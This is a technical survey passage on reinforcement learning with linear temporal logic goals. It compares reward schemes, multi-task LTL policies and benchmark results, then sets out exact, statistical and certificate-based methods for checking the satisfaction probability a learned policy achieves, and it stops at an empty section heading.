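For GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬c, a generalized Büchi automaton needs only one live state and two sets of accepting transitions, one for a and one for b. A run succeeds if it takes transitions from both sets infinitely often. Converting this into an ordinary Büchi automaton fixes an order, a and then b, with one accepting transition per round. The agent then gets fewer rewards, and gets none for visiting b when a is next in the order.

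The scheme of Hasanbeig and colleagues, which rewards each accepting set not yet visited in the current round, keeps the compact automaton. The list of remaining sets determines the reward but is not part of the state the policy uses to choose actions. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, show how this can fail. In their example, eight rooms open onto one corridor, and the robot has to enter two of them repeatedly while avoiding four others. The product state is the same whenever the robot is in the corridor, so a deterministic policy always chooses the same room. The policy fails because it lacks a bit of memory, as in the mailroom and charger problem.

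Their remedy adds one bit per accepting set to the automaton's state. A bit becomes 1 when the run visits its set, and all bits return to 0 once the run has visited every set. A transition earns a reward if it belongs to a set whose bit is 0. The agent can therefore visit the sets in whatever order suits the building's layout and receive a reward for each.

With n accepting sets, the augmented automaton is about (2ⁿ − 1)/n times as large as the ordinary Büchi automaton. The factor is 1.5 for two sets, 6.2 for five and about 102 for ten. In the eight-room example, where moves succeed nine times out of ten, Oura and colleagues trained 100 agents using Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.95. Agents learned policies that satisfied the formula with both automata, but they learned faster with the augmented one. The method without memory bits failed, as expected.

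Oura and colleagues prove that, for a discount factor close enough to one, the learned policy satisfies the formula with probability above zero whenever some memoryless policy on the product does. This guarantee is weaker than the term "optimal policy" suggests, because it would allow a policy that takes a ramp and succeeds with probability 0.6 even if a slower route were certain to succeed. They leave maximizing the probability to future work.

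The memory bits do not cause this problem. Between two resets, the run can earn at most n rewards, so it earns infinitely many exactly when it visits every accepting set infinitely often. The rewarded transitions can therefore serve as the accepting transitions of an ordinary Büchi condition, and the terminal-state scheme applies to them unchanged. This combination keeps the more frequent rewards and achieves the maximum satisfaction probability when ζ is close enough to one.

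### Learning through a differentiable simulator

Some newer physics simulators calculate how the next state would change if the action changed slightly. A learner can follow this derivative through a whole run and adjust its policy directly, often with far fewer runs than trial and error needs. Labels make this difficult because a small movement usually leaves a label such as "at the charger" false, so the derivative is zero.

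In 2025 Bozkurt, Belta and Lin combined LTL with differentiable simulators by using soft labels, which can take values between true and false. For example, the label for being at the charger might be 0.27 when the robot is 10 centimetres away and 0.38 when it is 5 centimetres away. Moving closer raises the value, so the derivative shows which way the robot should move. The three researchers reported higher rewards and shorter training times than with ordinary labels.

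A soft label of this simple kind also changes the objective. If the automaton combines partial visits as though they were independent chances, a robot that hovers 10 centimetres from the charger for ten steps gets a visit score of 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 0.96, without touching it. Making the label sharper reduces the error but flattens the derivative away from the boundary. A policy trained this way still needs testing with the original labels.

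### Which remedies keep the optimal policy

| Remedy | Optimal policy unchanged? | Condition, or how it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Replay from every automaton state | yes, with Q-learning | the reward scheme must itself be correct; policy-gradient methods need a correction |
| Potential-based shaping | yes, if the terms cancel | time limits and undiscounted steps can leave a payment for near misses |
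| One option per edge | no | each option ignores what follows it |
| Cheapest path of edge policies (DiRL) | no | a fixed path cannot react, and each edge policy is still short-sighted |
| Biased exploration | yes, in the limit | the agent must keep trying every action |
| Memory bits for accepting sets | yes, with a correct reward scheme | the discounted reward of Oura and colleagues ensures only a positive probability |
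| Soft labels in a differentiable simulator | not in general | partial visits can count as progress |

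## Training one policy for many formulas

Every method described so far trains a policy for one formula. If the user changes "fetch the coffee, then go to the office" to "fetch the mail, then go to the office", the automaton changes and the robot has to train again. The alternative is to train one neural network that takes the formula as an additional input. The designer draws training formulas from some distribution, and the network learns to maximize the average probability of satisfying them. It should then handle new formulas without further training, which researchers call zero-shot generalization.

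Formulas can have any length, but a network has a fixed number of inputs. The input must also change as the robot makes progress, because the policy still needs the memory that the automaton state supplied.

### Rewriting the formula

LTL2Action, which Pashootan Vaezipoor and colleagues published in 2021, uses the formula itself as the memory. After each step, rewriting rules like those behind the LDBA construction turn the formula into what remains to be done. For example, F(mailroom ∧ F charger) becomes F charger once the robot reaches the mailroom. A graph neural network encodes the syntax tree of the current formula as a list of numbers, which the policy receives along with its observation of the environment. In training, the agent earns a reward of 1 when the formula becomes "true".

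Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, point out that this reward restricts the method to guarantee formulas, whose satisfaction can be confirmed after finitely many steps. Rewriting GF charger always gives GF charger, so the agent never receives the reward.

### Sequences of labels that lead to acceptance

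*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) replaces the formula with a plan taken from its LDBA. A plan is a sequence of pairs, each with a set of labels to reach and a set to avoid on the way. For the coffee task, the first pair is "reach coffee, avoid plant" and the second is "reach office, avoid plant". One part of the network encodes the sets, and a recurrent network combines the encodings from last to first, so that the nearest subgoal has the most influence.

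In each training episode, the agent is given a random sequence of labels instead of a formula. At first the sequence is a single label to reach, and later sequences are longer and include labels to avoid. The agent gets 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for reaching a label it should avoid, and either event ends the episode. Given a new formula, the program builds the LDBA, lists every path to an accepting cycle, and uses the learned value function to pick the most promising path. It chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

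For GF formulas, the plan is infinite, so the program truncates it after k repetitions of its loop. FG formulas also need the automaton's jump, and for them truncating the plan can change which policy is best. For FG charger, k rounds of the accepting loop are k consecutive readings of "charger". Suppose the robot slides off the charging mat once in a hundred steps and k is 10. Ignoring discounting, the mat is worth 0.91 − 0.09, or about 0.83, while the wall charger, which works with probability 0.8, is worth 0.8. An agent that optimizes this truncated task chooses the mat, although the robot will almost surely slide off eventually.

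Listing every path also takes a lot of computation. A formula that requires visits to ten rooms in any order has an automaton with 1,024 states, and there are more than 3.6 million possible orders.

### One subgoal at a time

GenZ-LTL, introduced in *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025), gives the network only the next subgoal, which consists of one label to reach and a set to avoid. Long, unfamiliar sequences of subgoals cause no difficulty because the policy never receives the whole sequence. In training, the agent gets a random subgoal and, on completing it, another, until it violates one or runs out of time.

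The network's input often does not need to identify the labels involved. For a robot with a separate distance sensor for each colour of region, Guo and colleagues give the network the readings for the colour to reach, along with the smallest distance in each direction to any colour to avoid. The policy can therefore learn to reach and avoid regions without learning each colour separately. This requires sensors that work the same way for every label.

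The agent also treats the labels to avoid as a constraint. It learns a second value function that estimates the worst violation on the rest of the run, and it uses a penalty weight that varies by state. When several subgoals would advance the automaton, it picks the one with the best balance of progress and safety. GF formulas give an endless series of subgoals. For FG charger, once the automaton is in its accepting state, the subgoal is to read "charger" again at the next step. However, subgoals are defined for any nondeterministic Büchi automaton, even one that isn't good for MDPs, so the agent may be unable to undo a wrong guess.

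Ignoring later subgoals can hurt performance even when every guess is right, as it did for the robot that fetched its coffee in the wrong room. Abate and colleagues give an example with two rooms that both contain a parcel and that the agent enters on one-way conveyor belts. The task is to get a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, with equal probability. Both tasks start with the same subgoal, so a policy that receives only the first subgoal succeeds at most half the time.

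### Labels with parameters

The methods above assume a fixed list of labels. But a robot arm might have to move a cube to any point in its workspace, and dividing each of three axes into 20 intervals would give 8,000 labels. PlatoLTL, by Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), instead uses predicates such as "the cube is at position x", and a small network for each predicate converts the coordinates directly into part of the goal encoding.

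PlatoLTL is an add-on for existing methods. Cloete and colleagues demonstrate it on StructLTL, a relative of DeepLTL whose sequences consist of Boolean formulas over the labels. PlatoLTL inherits the LDBA, so it covers GF and FG formulas, such as cycling a cube between two positions forever. It also adds potential-based shaping based on rough measures of how close each predicate is to being true. This shaping does not correct an underlying reward that favours speed over certainty. Cloete and colleagues report that in their hardest environment the additions raised success rates from near zero to between 75% and 97%.

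### Formulas attached to automaton states

SemLTL, by Abate and colleagues, encodes the remaining task, as LTL2Action does, but extends this idea to all of LTL. It uses an LDBA construction that labels each state with two formulas. The main formula is the remaining task, and the breakpoint formula tracks recurring obligations. For GF charger, the breakpoint formula is F charger. Each time it becomes "true", the automaton signals acceptance and resets it.

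The network receives numerical features of these formulas rather than their syntax trees. One feature, "trueness", replaces each temporal subformula with an independent yes-or-no variable and computes the share of assignments that make the whole formula true. F mailroom ∧ FG charger has trueness 1/4, since both parts must hold. A visit to the mailroom leaves FG charger, which has trueness 1/2, so the feature for the label "mailroom" is the increase, +0.25. The feature for "charger" is 0 because charging now makes no lasting progress. After the jump, the main formula is G charger, and the feature for leaving the charger is −0.5. Trueness is a crude measure, since F a ∧ G ¬a also gets 1/4 although nothing can satisfy it.

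A second feature records which labels will matter after a given label, so the agent in the conveyor example can determine whether to prepare for the hammer or the wrench. In that example, SemLTL succeeded about half the time without this feature, while an agent with it learned the optimal policy.

Each training episode uses a random formula and gives a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state. The formulas get harder as training proceeds. Because each automaton state carries its own description, the program builds only the states that the run reaches. On one family of tasks in a letter grid, the automata averaged 1,072 states, but SemLTL built fewer than seven per run and succeeded in 91% of runs. LTL2Action succeeded in 12%, and DeepLTL produced no action within 600 seconds. Where DeepLTL could list all paths, it sometimes did better than SemLTL, such as 0.98 against 0.93 on a family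 of navigation tasks.

### Paths that the environment does not allow

An automaton describes which label sequences satisfy a formula, but the robot may be unable to produce some of them. For example, the automaton for F mailroom ∧ F charger can accept in three ways: by reading both labels at once, the mailroom first, or the charger first. In the building with the mailroom and the one-way charging dock, only mailroom first is possible, because no cell has both labels and a docked robot never leaves the dock.

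A planner that takes the shortest path through the automaton will pick the one that reads both labels at once. The designer can rule this out by listing the label combinations that can occur, but such a list does not exclude the path that docks at the charger first. As Cloete and colleagues describe it, StructLTL uses a depth-first search to extract a path from the automaton state alone. If the search returns the charger-first path, the robot succeeds with probability 0, although the best policy succeeds with probability 1.

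A learned value function can avoid the mistake if it covers the whole path. DeepLTL estimates the value of each complete sequence from the robot's current position, so after training in buildings with one-way docks, it should assign almost no value to docking first. GenZ-LTL compares only the next subgoals, so if the charger is nearer than the mailroom, the charger scores higher and the robot docks.

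To deal with impossible subgoals, GenZ-LTL sets a time limit based on the longest time a subgoal took after training had converged. If the robot exceeds the limit, it tries another subgoal. This helps with a locked door, but not after the robot has docked, because the remaining subgoal then also times out and the method returns failure. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such a failure doesn't prove the formula is unsatisfiable. They suggest that if the robot can return to its starting position, it can try the possible sequences one after another.

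### Which optimality results survive

Jackermeier and Abate extend the bound for eventual discounting from one formula to many. The extended bound limits the average loss over the training distribution, so a policy may still fail completely on a rare formula.

However, they discount every step instead of using eventual discounting, because they also want fast policies. They say the result is "not guaranteed to be probability-optimal". Discounting every step brings back the preference for quick, risky routes over slow, certain ones. They describe a variant with eventual discounting but leave testing it to future work.

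Neural networks weaken some of the guarantees further. The inequality behind the bound relates a policy's true expected reward to its satisfaction probability, and it holds for every policy, including one that a network computes. But the convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action, so it doesn't cover networks. All these methods can use proximal policy optimization, which improves a network's policy in small steps and may settle on one far from the best. DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL also choose their paths with a learned value function, and nothing bounds its error.

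The theorem that a memoryless policy on the product suffices also assumes that the policy can tell automaton states apart. If two states have the same encoding, the policy loses part of its memory. This loss limits success to 50% in the conveyor example.

### Where the methods fail to generalize

*SpecRLBench* provides 19 environment variants across three settings. In a seven-by-seven letter grid, the agent has 75 steps to visit letters in random positions. In a continuous world of coloured zones, a point robot, a car or a four-legged robot has 1,000 steps. The third setting uses a robot arm with seven joints. The formulas for finite tasks require the agent to reach regions in order, avoid others on the way, or both. The infinite tasks cover response, as in G(a → F b), recurrence, as in GF a ∧ GF b, and persistence, as in FG a, each combined with regions to avoid.

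The benchmark separates formulas like those in training from unseen ones with longer or differently structured automata. Two further methods take part. RAD-embeddings encodes a finite automaton with a pre-trained network, and GCRL-LTL searches the automaton for a sequence of goals. The success rates for familiar and unseen formulas are:

| Method | Letter grid | Coloured zones | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
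| LTL2Action | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.04 | 0.37 → 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.85 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

GenZ-LTL's performance drops least on unfamiliar formulas because its policy receives the same kind of input for them as for familiar ones. But the benchmark places regions at random and seems to contain few irreversible choices like the dock or the conveyor belts, so it hardly tests the weakness of pursuing one subgoal at a time.

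Success rates fell further with the car and the four-legged robot, with camera images instead of distance sensors, and with moving zones. When several robots had to reach regions together using policies trained for a single robot, GenZ-LTL succeeded 69% of the time and DeepLTL 51%. A central program followed the shortest path through the automaton, which may not be the best way to divide the work among the robots.

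### What a success rate measures

For the finite tasks, a success rate is the share of runs that satisfy the formula before the episode ends. These are guarantee formulas, so a run that times out might have succeeded with more time. The rate is therefore a lower bound on the policy's probability of satisfying the formula without a deadline, apart from sampling error, which the next section covers. It does not measure how close the policy is to optimal.

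The success rate also depends on the formulas. In the letter grid and the coloured zones, each figure in the table averages over five formulas, so a policy that always failed on one and always succeeded on the rest would score 0.80. Jackermeier and Abate report rates between 0.97 and 1.00 for DeepLTL in the letter grid, but Guo and colleagues measured between 0.81 and 0.91 for the same method on four of the same formulas. One possible reason is that Guo and colleagues removed the randomness from the policy's choice of action, and an agent that always makes the same choice in the same place can get stuck in a loop.

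A finite run cannot show that a GF or FG formula is satisfied, so instead of a success rate, the benchmark reports the average number of visits to accepting states. This average covers only runs that did not violate a safety constraint, and the benchmark reports the violation rate separately, so a policy that often violates the constraint can still have a high average. In the recurrence tasks with coloured zones, DeepLTL averaged about 45 visits but violated the constraint in 34% of runs.

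A low violation rate doesn't show that a policy satisfies the formula either. On the robot arm's persistence tasks, GenZ-LTL had a violation rate of 0.00 but averaged only one accepting visit. An arm that stayed in the target region would make one at every step, so the policy avoided the forbidden regions but did not stay in the target as FG requires.

Good values on both measures do not determine the satisfaction probability. In one of the zone tasks of Guo and colleagues, GenZ-LTL violated the constraint in 3% of runs, each ten times as long as a training episode. If the risk stays the same over time, about 5% of runs go a hundred such periods without a violation, and the probability of satisfying the formula is zero. The reported figures are also consistent with violations that come only from a few unlucky layouts, with the robot safe forever in the others, in which case the probability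 could be as high as 0.97.

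## Checking the probability a learned policy achieves

When training ends, the user has a policy and usually a number that comes with it, the learner's value for the starting state. It is tempting to read that value as the probability of satisfying the formula. But it can differ both from the probability that the policy achieves and from the highest probability that any policy could achieve. Three cases from earlier sections show how far apart the numbers can be:

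| Case | Learner's value | Policy's probability | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery charging mat, terminal-state scheme with ζ = 0.5 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.8 |
| "Deferred" model, terminal-state scheme with low ζ | about 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Charger visited about every 1,000 steps, discount factors 0.99 and 0.99999 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

In these cases the reward scheme causes the gap, but learning from samples adds further errors. Q-learning updates each entry with the largest estimate in the next state, and the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If ten actions are each worth 0.5 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest averages about 0.65. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the action from one table and reading its value from another, but a separate check based only on the policy's behavior is still needed.

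### Exact checking on a known model

If someone knows the environment's transition probabilities, a program can calculate the policy's satisfaction probability in three steps.

1. It fixes the policy's action, or mixture of actions, in every product state. No choices remain, so the product becomes a Markov chain.
2. It finds the recurrent sets, which a run never leaves once it has entered them. States in a set with an accepting transition get probability 1, and states in the other recurrent sets get 0.
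3. For each remaining state, the probability is the average over the possible next states. This gives one linear equation per state, which the program solves.

The second step excludes the inflated values that Q-learning can give to the loop between hall and mat. The program identifies the loop as a recurrent set without an accepting transition and assigns 0 to both states.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Mungojerrie*, demonstrate the procedure on a gambler who has 5 units and wants 7. She can stake one, two or three units on a fair coin, provided that her wealth stays between 0 and 7, and she fails if it drops to 1 for a second time. Since every bet is fair, no strategy can reach 7 with a probability above 5/7. The strategy that the tool learned achieves this maximum, and it never lets her wealth drop to 1. One strategy of this kind stakes two units at 5, three at 3 and one at 6.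 If x₅, x₃ and x₆ are the probabilities of success from these amounts, the equations are

x₅ = ½ + ½x₃, x₃ = ½x₆, x₆ = ½ + ½x₅,

and the solution has x₅ = 5/7, or about 0.714. A gambler who always stakes one unit succeeds with probability 25/36, about 0.694. Noise in a Q-table could easily hide a difference of 0.02, but the exact calculation shows it at once.

Hahn and colleagues checked their terminal-state scheme in this way on 21 models, only two of which had a maximum probability below 1. The maximum was 0.823 on "frozenSmall", a slippery lake with 16 cells, and 0.5 on "dpenny", which has 52 states. The largest model had 122 states and a nine-state automaton, so exact checking took little effort.

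The method is also useful for comparing automata. In another test with Mungojerrie, the agent randomly enters one of two long chains. In the first it reads x for a while but eventually only y, and in the second it reads y for a while but eventually only x. The formula is FG x ∨ GF y, which a good policy satisfies with probability 1. After 2,000 episodes, learning with an automaton that lets the agent revise its choice reliably produced such a policy. With an equivalent automaton that forces the agent to commit early, the learned policies mostly achieved a probability of 0.5.

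*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* uses the model checker PRISM to compute the satisfaction probability of learned policies and plots it against the number of training steps. A reward curve can level off at a wrong policy without showing that it is wrong. Shao and Kwiatkowska could see that some of their parameter settings missed the optimum because the plotted probability stayed below the known maximum. They criticise earlier work for judging its parameters only by values or rewards, although Hahn and colleagues had already checked policies exactly.

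With an LDBA, the product's probability can be lower than the probability of satisfying the formula, because the policy also chooses the automaton's jumps. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a policy for FG a that always keeps the automaton in its waiting state. If a robot settles at the wall charger with probability 0.8 but its policy never takes the automaton's jump, it satisfies FG charger with probability 0.8 but has probability 0 in the product. To measure the probability of satisfying the formula itself, the program can keep the LDBA as the policy's memory and use a separate deterministic Rabin automaton to check the labels.

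Exact checkers can also be inaccurate, because many solve the equations by repeated updating and stop when the values barely change. Suppose a robot reaches its charger with probability 10⁻⁷ at each step. It will eventually get there with probability 1, but a program that starts from zero and stops once no value changes by more than one in a million returns nearly 0. Interval iteration, which Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege introduced for MDPs in 2014, avoids this error by approaching the answer from both above and below.

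Exact checking is also limited by the size of the model. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues timed it on standard benchmarks in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015). Exact checking took almost six minutes on a protocol with 17 million states and ran out of time on a system with 29 million. It finished one model with 616 billion states in under two minutes, so the number of states alone does not determine the difficulty.

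### Estimating the probability from runs

Without a model, the user can run the policy many times and count successes. This is simple if the task ends, because each run then either succeeds or fails. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs are enough to estimate the probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, that is 18,445 runs for an error of 0.01 and about 1.8 million for an error of 0.001.

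The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the environment, so 18,445 are enough whether it has nine cells or a billion. On a physical robot, however, 18,445 one-minute runs take almost 13 days. Telling the two gambling strategies apart would take about that many runs of each.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when a policy almost always succeeds. Suppose 300 runs all succeed. A policy that fails 1% of the time would do this with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the user can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly, gives this bound, while Hoeffding's inequality gives only 7%. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% at the same confidence level still takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

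A tighter interval is useful only if it still contains the true probability at least as often as its stated confidence level. The textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) from the success rate p observed over n runs. After 300 successes in 300 runs, p is 1 and the interval has width zero, even though the runs don't prove that the policy never fails. Verifying systems by simulation is usually called *statistical model checking*, and *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) addresses how to make its statistical claims hold.

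A user who only needs to know whether the probability is above some threshold can often stop much sooner. Abraham Wald's sequential test, which Daca and colleagues use, updates a likelihood ratio after each run and stops when the ratio is decisive. To distinguish a probability of at least 0.91 from one of at most 0.89, with an error rate of 1% either way, the test needs about 230 runs on average if the true probability is 0.99 and about 2,100 if it is 0.91. Hoeffding's inequality gives about 23,000 in both cases. The test must be designed for early stopping, because someone who recomputes an ordinary 95% interval after every run and stops when it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

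### Testing the policy that looked best

Designers often train several policies and keep the one with the highest success rate. Suppose 20 training runs with different random seeds all produce policies with a true satisfaction probability of 0.80, and the designer tests each policy 100 times. The observed rates have a standard deviation of 0.04, and the best of the 20 averages about 0.87. Reporting this figure overstates the policy's probability by about 0.07, even though every simulation was run correctly. The same bias occurs when a designer saves the policy at many points during training and keeps the best version, or tunes ζ on the same runs used to report the final result.

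The simplest remedy is to test the chosen policy on 18,445 new runs that weren't used to choose it, which gives the usual guarantee. If new runs are impossible, the designer can make the intervals for all 20 policies hold at once by allowing each interval a failure probability of 0.05/20. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 33,400 runs per policy, or 668,000 in total.

Fresh runs give an unbiased estimate of the probability that the chosen policy achieves, but they do not show whether a better policy exists. For example, a policy that always takes the ramp may pass a test for "at least 0.85" even though taking the lift would succeed with certainty. Estimating the best achievable probability requires exploration under the conditions described in the section on finite samples.

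### When a finite run is long enough

No finite run can show for certain whether GF charger is satisfied. Running longer does not solve this, because some transition may be too rare to appear in a run of any given length.

Daca and colleagues solve this problem for a fixed policy by assuming a known lower bound on p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability. During a run, their algorithm records the transitions taken and looks for a candidate, a set of states that the run now moves among without leaving. If the candidate is not closed, at least one of its states has an exit with probability at least p_min. If p_min is 0.01, 459 visits to a state without leaving the candidate rule out such an exit from that state at 99% confidence. Any state in the candidate might have the exit, so the run has to visit each of them that often.

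A run may also pass through several false candidates, and each is another chance to stop too early. The algorithm therefore demands more evidence from each new one. For a total error of at most δ, the i-th candidate needs

(i + log₂(1/δ)) / log₂(1/(1 − p_min))

visits to each of its states, counted from the moment it becomes a candidate. With δ and p_min both 0.01, this is about 530 visits for the first candidate and 69 more for each later one. The allowed errors are δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, which add up to δ.

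When a candidate passes, the algorithm ends the run and checks whether the candidate is accepting. This gives a yes-or-no answer for any LTL formula, and that answer is wrong with probability at most δ. The expected success rate is therefore within δ of the true satisfaction probability. With δ = 0.001 and 18,445 runs, the total error is at most 0.011 with 95% confidence.

Earlier methods fixed the length of the runs in advance from p_min and the number of states. This length grows like (1/p_min)^|S|, which is 10²⁰ for p_min = 0.01 and ten states. Deciding when to stop by watching the run makes the method practical for many systems. On a communication protocol with 40 million states, it took 20 seconds, while exact checking ran out of time.

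Simulation can still be slow or run out of time on small systems. It reached the time limit on a 39-state chain that the researchers had designed to be hard for simulation, although exact checking solved the chain in 2 seconds. Another chain has 6,002 states and ends in one of two recurrent sets of 500 states each. Simulation took 431 seconds on this chain because it had to visit all 500 states in a set repeatedly, while exact checking took 1.2 seconds.

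For a robot with continuous position and speed, the method does not work without changes, because the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. Treating nearby states as one would not be exact, since a neural network may choose different actions for them.

### Dividing a continuous space into boxes

Abstraction replaces the continuous space with finitely many boxes and then applies the methods for finite models. To be safe, it has to account for every point in a box, so for each box a program computes all the actions the neural network could choose there and all the boxes the robot could reach next. Each transition then has a range of probabilities, and the checker assumes the worst value in the range.

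Suppose a policy keeps the robot close to one wall of a corridor, where it never falls, but the risk of falling rises to 0.01 per step at the other side. If the whole corridor is one box, the program can only bound the risk between 0 and 0.01 per step, so it guarantees a probability of at least 0.37 of not falling in 100 steps. If it divides the corridor into ten strips and can show that the robot stays in the strip next to the wall, where the risk is at most 0.001 per step, the guarantee rises to 0.90.

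Over an infinite run, both guarantees are zero, just as a patrolling robot that keeps running a tiny risk of falling eventually falls. Edoardo Bacci and David Parker, who developed abstractions for neural policies in 2020 and 2022 papers, avoid this problem by bounding the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps.

Finer boxes give better bounds but require more computation. Cart-Pole has four variables, so dividing each into 100 intervals gives 10⁸ boxes. A robot arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, would need 10²⁸. Practical methods refine only the regions that matter, but the examples are still small control problems such as balancing a pendulum.

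### Certificates that look one step ahead

A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state and satisfies certain inequalities about the next step. A theorem shows that these inequalities imply a property of infinite runs, so one can prove the property without dividing the state space into boxes or running simulations.

The simplest kind bounds the probability of reaching a bad state. It uses a function h that is never negative, is at least 1 in the stairwell, and does not increase in expectation from one step to the next. The last property makes h a supermartingale. The robot then falls with probability at most h(start). If it fell more often, the expected value of h would rise above h(start), because h is at least 1 whenever the robot falls.

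For example, at each step a robot in a corridor reaches a dock with probability 0.5, falls down a stairwell with probability 0.05, and otherwise stays in the corridor. Once it reaches the dock, it stays there. The value of h is 0 at the dock and 1 in the stairwell. If h is 0.10 in the corridor, its expected next value is 0.05 + 0.45 · 0.10 = 0.095, which is lower, so the robot falls with probability at most 0.10. If h is 0.08 in the corridor, its expected next value is 0.086, which is higher, so a bound of 0.08 fails the check. The true probability of falling is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.091.

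Objectives such as GF charger need a different inequality. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, gave the first certificate for all omega-regular objectives. It uses the Streett condition, which consists of pairs (A, B). A run satisfies a pair if it visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often. The certificate for a pair is a function V that is never negative and changes as follows:

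- in states of A outside B, the expected next value is lower than the current one by at least some fixed ε > 0;
- in states of B, it may be higher, but by no more than some fixed M;
- in all other states, it is not higher.

V is like a store of fuel that visits to A use up and only visits to B can refill. Since V cannot become negative, a run that visits A infinitely often almost surely visits B infinitely often too. The proof uses a convergence theorem that Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund published in 1971.

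For GF charger, A contains every state and B contains the charger. Suppose a robot away from the charger returns with probability 0.1 at each step, and V is 0 at the charger and 10 elsewhere. Away from the charger, the expected next value of V is 0.9 · 10 = 9, a decrease of 1. At the charger, V can rise by at most 10. Together, the expected decrease and the bounded rise prove that the robot visits the charger infinitely often with probability 1. Any LTL formula can be translated into a deterministic Streett automaton, which gives a list of such pairs, and each pair needs its own function.

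The method also works for continuous states. In an example from Abate and colleagues, a variable x starts at 100. At each step, the controller halves x and noise adds between −0.1 and 0.1. The formula requires x to enter the interval from −1 to 1 and stay there, without first falling below −1. The certificate V is x + 1 until x enters the interval, and 0 afterwards. While x is at least 1, V falls by at least 0.5 per step on average.

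The proof also needs an invariant, a region the process provably never leaves, to exclude states in which the formula would fail. Here the invariant is that x never falls below −0.2 and, after entering the interval, never rises above 0.9.

Abate and colleagues compute V by fixing its form, for instance linear with unknown coefficients, and using a solver to find coefficients that satisfy the inequalities. The solver can find the invariant and the controller at the same time. If everything is piecewise linear and the policy and the invariant are given, the problem is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. With general polynomials the problem is still decidable, but they report that the decision procedures are feasible only for small instances.

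### Certifying a probability below one

The certificate of Abate and colleagues proves only that a formula holds with probability 1. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time has no such certificate, even if 80% is the best possible. Henzinger and colleagues extended the idea to lower bounds on the probability, using an LDBA and two functions. The safety function V_safe starts at or below a number η < 0, is at least 0 in automaton states from which acceptance is impossible, and falls by at least ε on average at each step while it is below 0. Its change in one step always lies in an interval of length M. The theorem then says that V_safe stays negative forever with probability at least

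1 − e^(8ηε/M²).

The second function, V_live, works like the fuel store and shows that a run almost surely either makes V_safe reach 0 or takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The probability of satisfying the formula is therefore at least the bound above.

Their running example is a point x on a line that moves at each step by a random amount between 2 to the left and 1 to the right. If it ever passes 100, it freezes there. The formula is GF(x ≤ 0). V_safe can be x − 100, which falls by 0.5 on average and has M = 3, and V_live can be essentially the remaining distance to 0. For a start at x = 3, the bound is within 10⁻¹⁸ of 1. For a start at x = 95, it is 0.89, although the point succeeds with probability above 0.999. Because a certificate gives only a lower bound, a low value may come from the choice of function rather than from the policy.

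The requirement that V_safe keeps falling on average excludes many ordinary environments. If the robot operates in a closed building and V_safe has a lowest value there, V_safe cannot keep falling by ε on average at every step, so no certificate of this kind gives a probability above zero. The point on the line avoids this problem because it can drift left without end. A designer can sometimes avoid it by adding a clock to the state, so that V_safe can keep falling as time passes.

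Henzinger and colleagues tested their prototype on random walks, and Abate and colleagues tested theirs on systems with piecewise linear dynamics. Neither method directly covers a neural network with thousands of parameters, because the solvers work only on polynomial or piecewise linear controllers of manageable size.

For neural policies, Chatterjee, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2023) describe a loop in which a learner trains a second network as the certificate and a verifier searches for states where an inequality fails. The learner then trains on those states in its next attempt. The verifier can cover a continuum of states by checking a grid of points with a safety margin that depends on how steeply the networks can change, so the amount of computation again rises quickly with the number of variables.

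The learner's value function is a natural starting point for a certificate. In the corridor example, the exact probability of falling meets all the conditions on h, and a learned estimate of it also meets them if it is slightly too high in the right way. The one-step check rejects estimates that fail the conditions, as it rejected 0.08, so a bad estimate does no harm. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) studies this connection, and *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) addresses completeness, which is whether a certificate exists whenever the property holds.

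All these proofs assume that the equations of motion and the noise distribution are known, and the result can depend sharply on them. In the halving example, the noise is at most 0.1 and x stays between −1 and 1 forever with probability 1. If the real noise is uniform between −0.6 and 0.6, x leaves the interval again and again with probability 1, so the probability of satisfying the formula is 0.

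## Adding costs, speed and safety constraints

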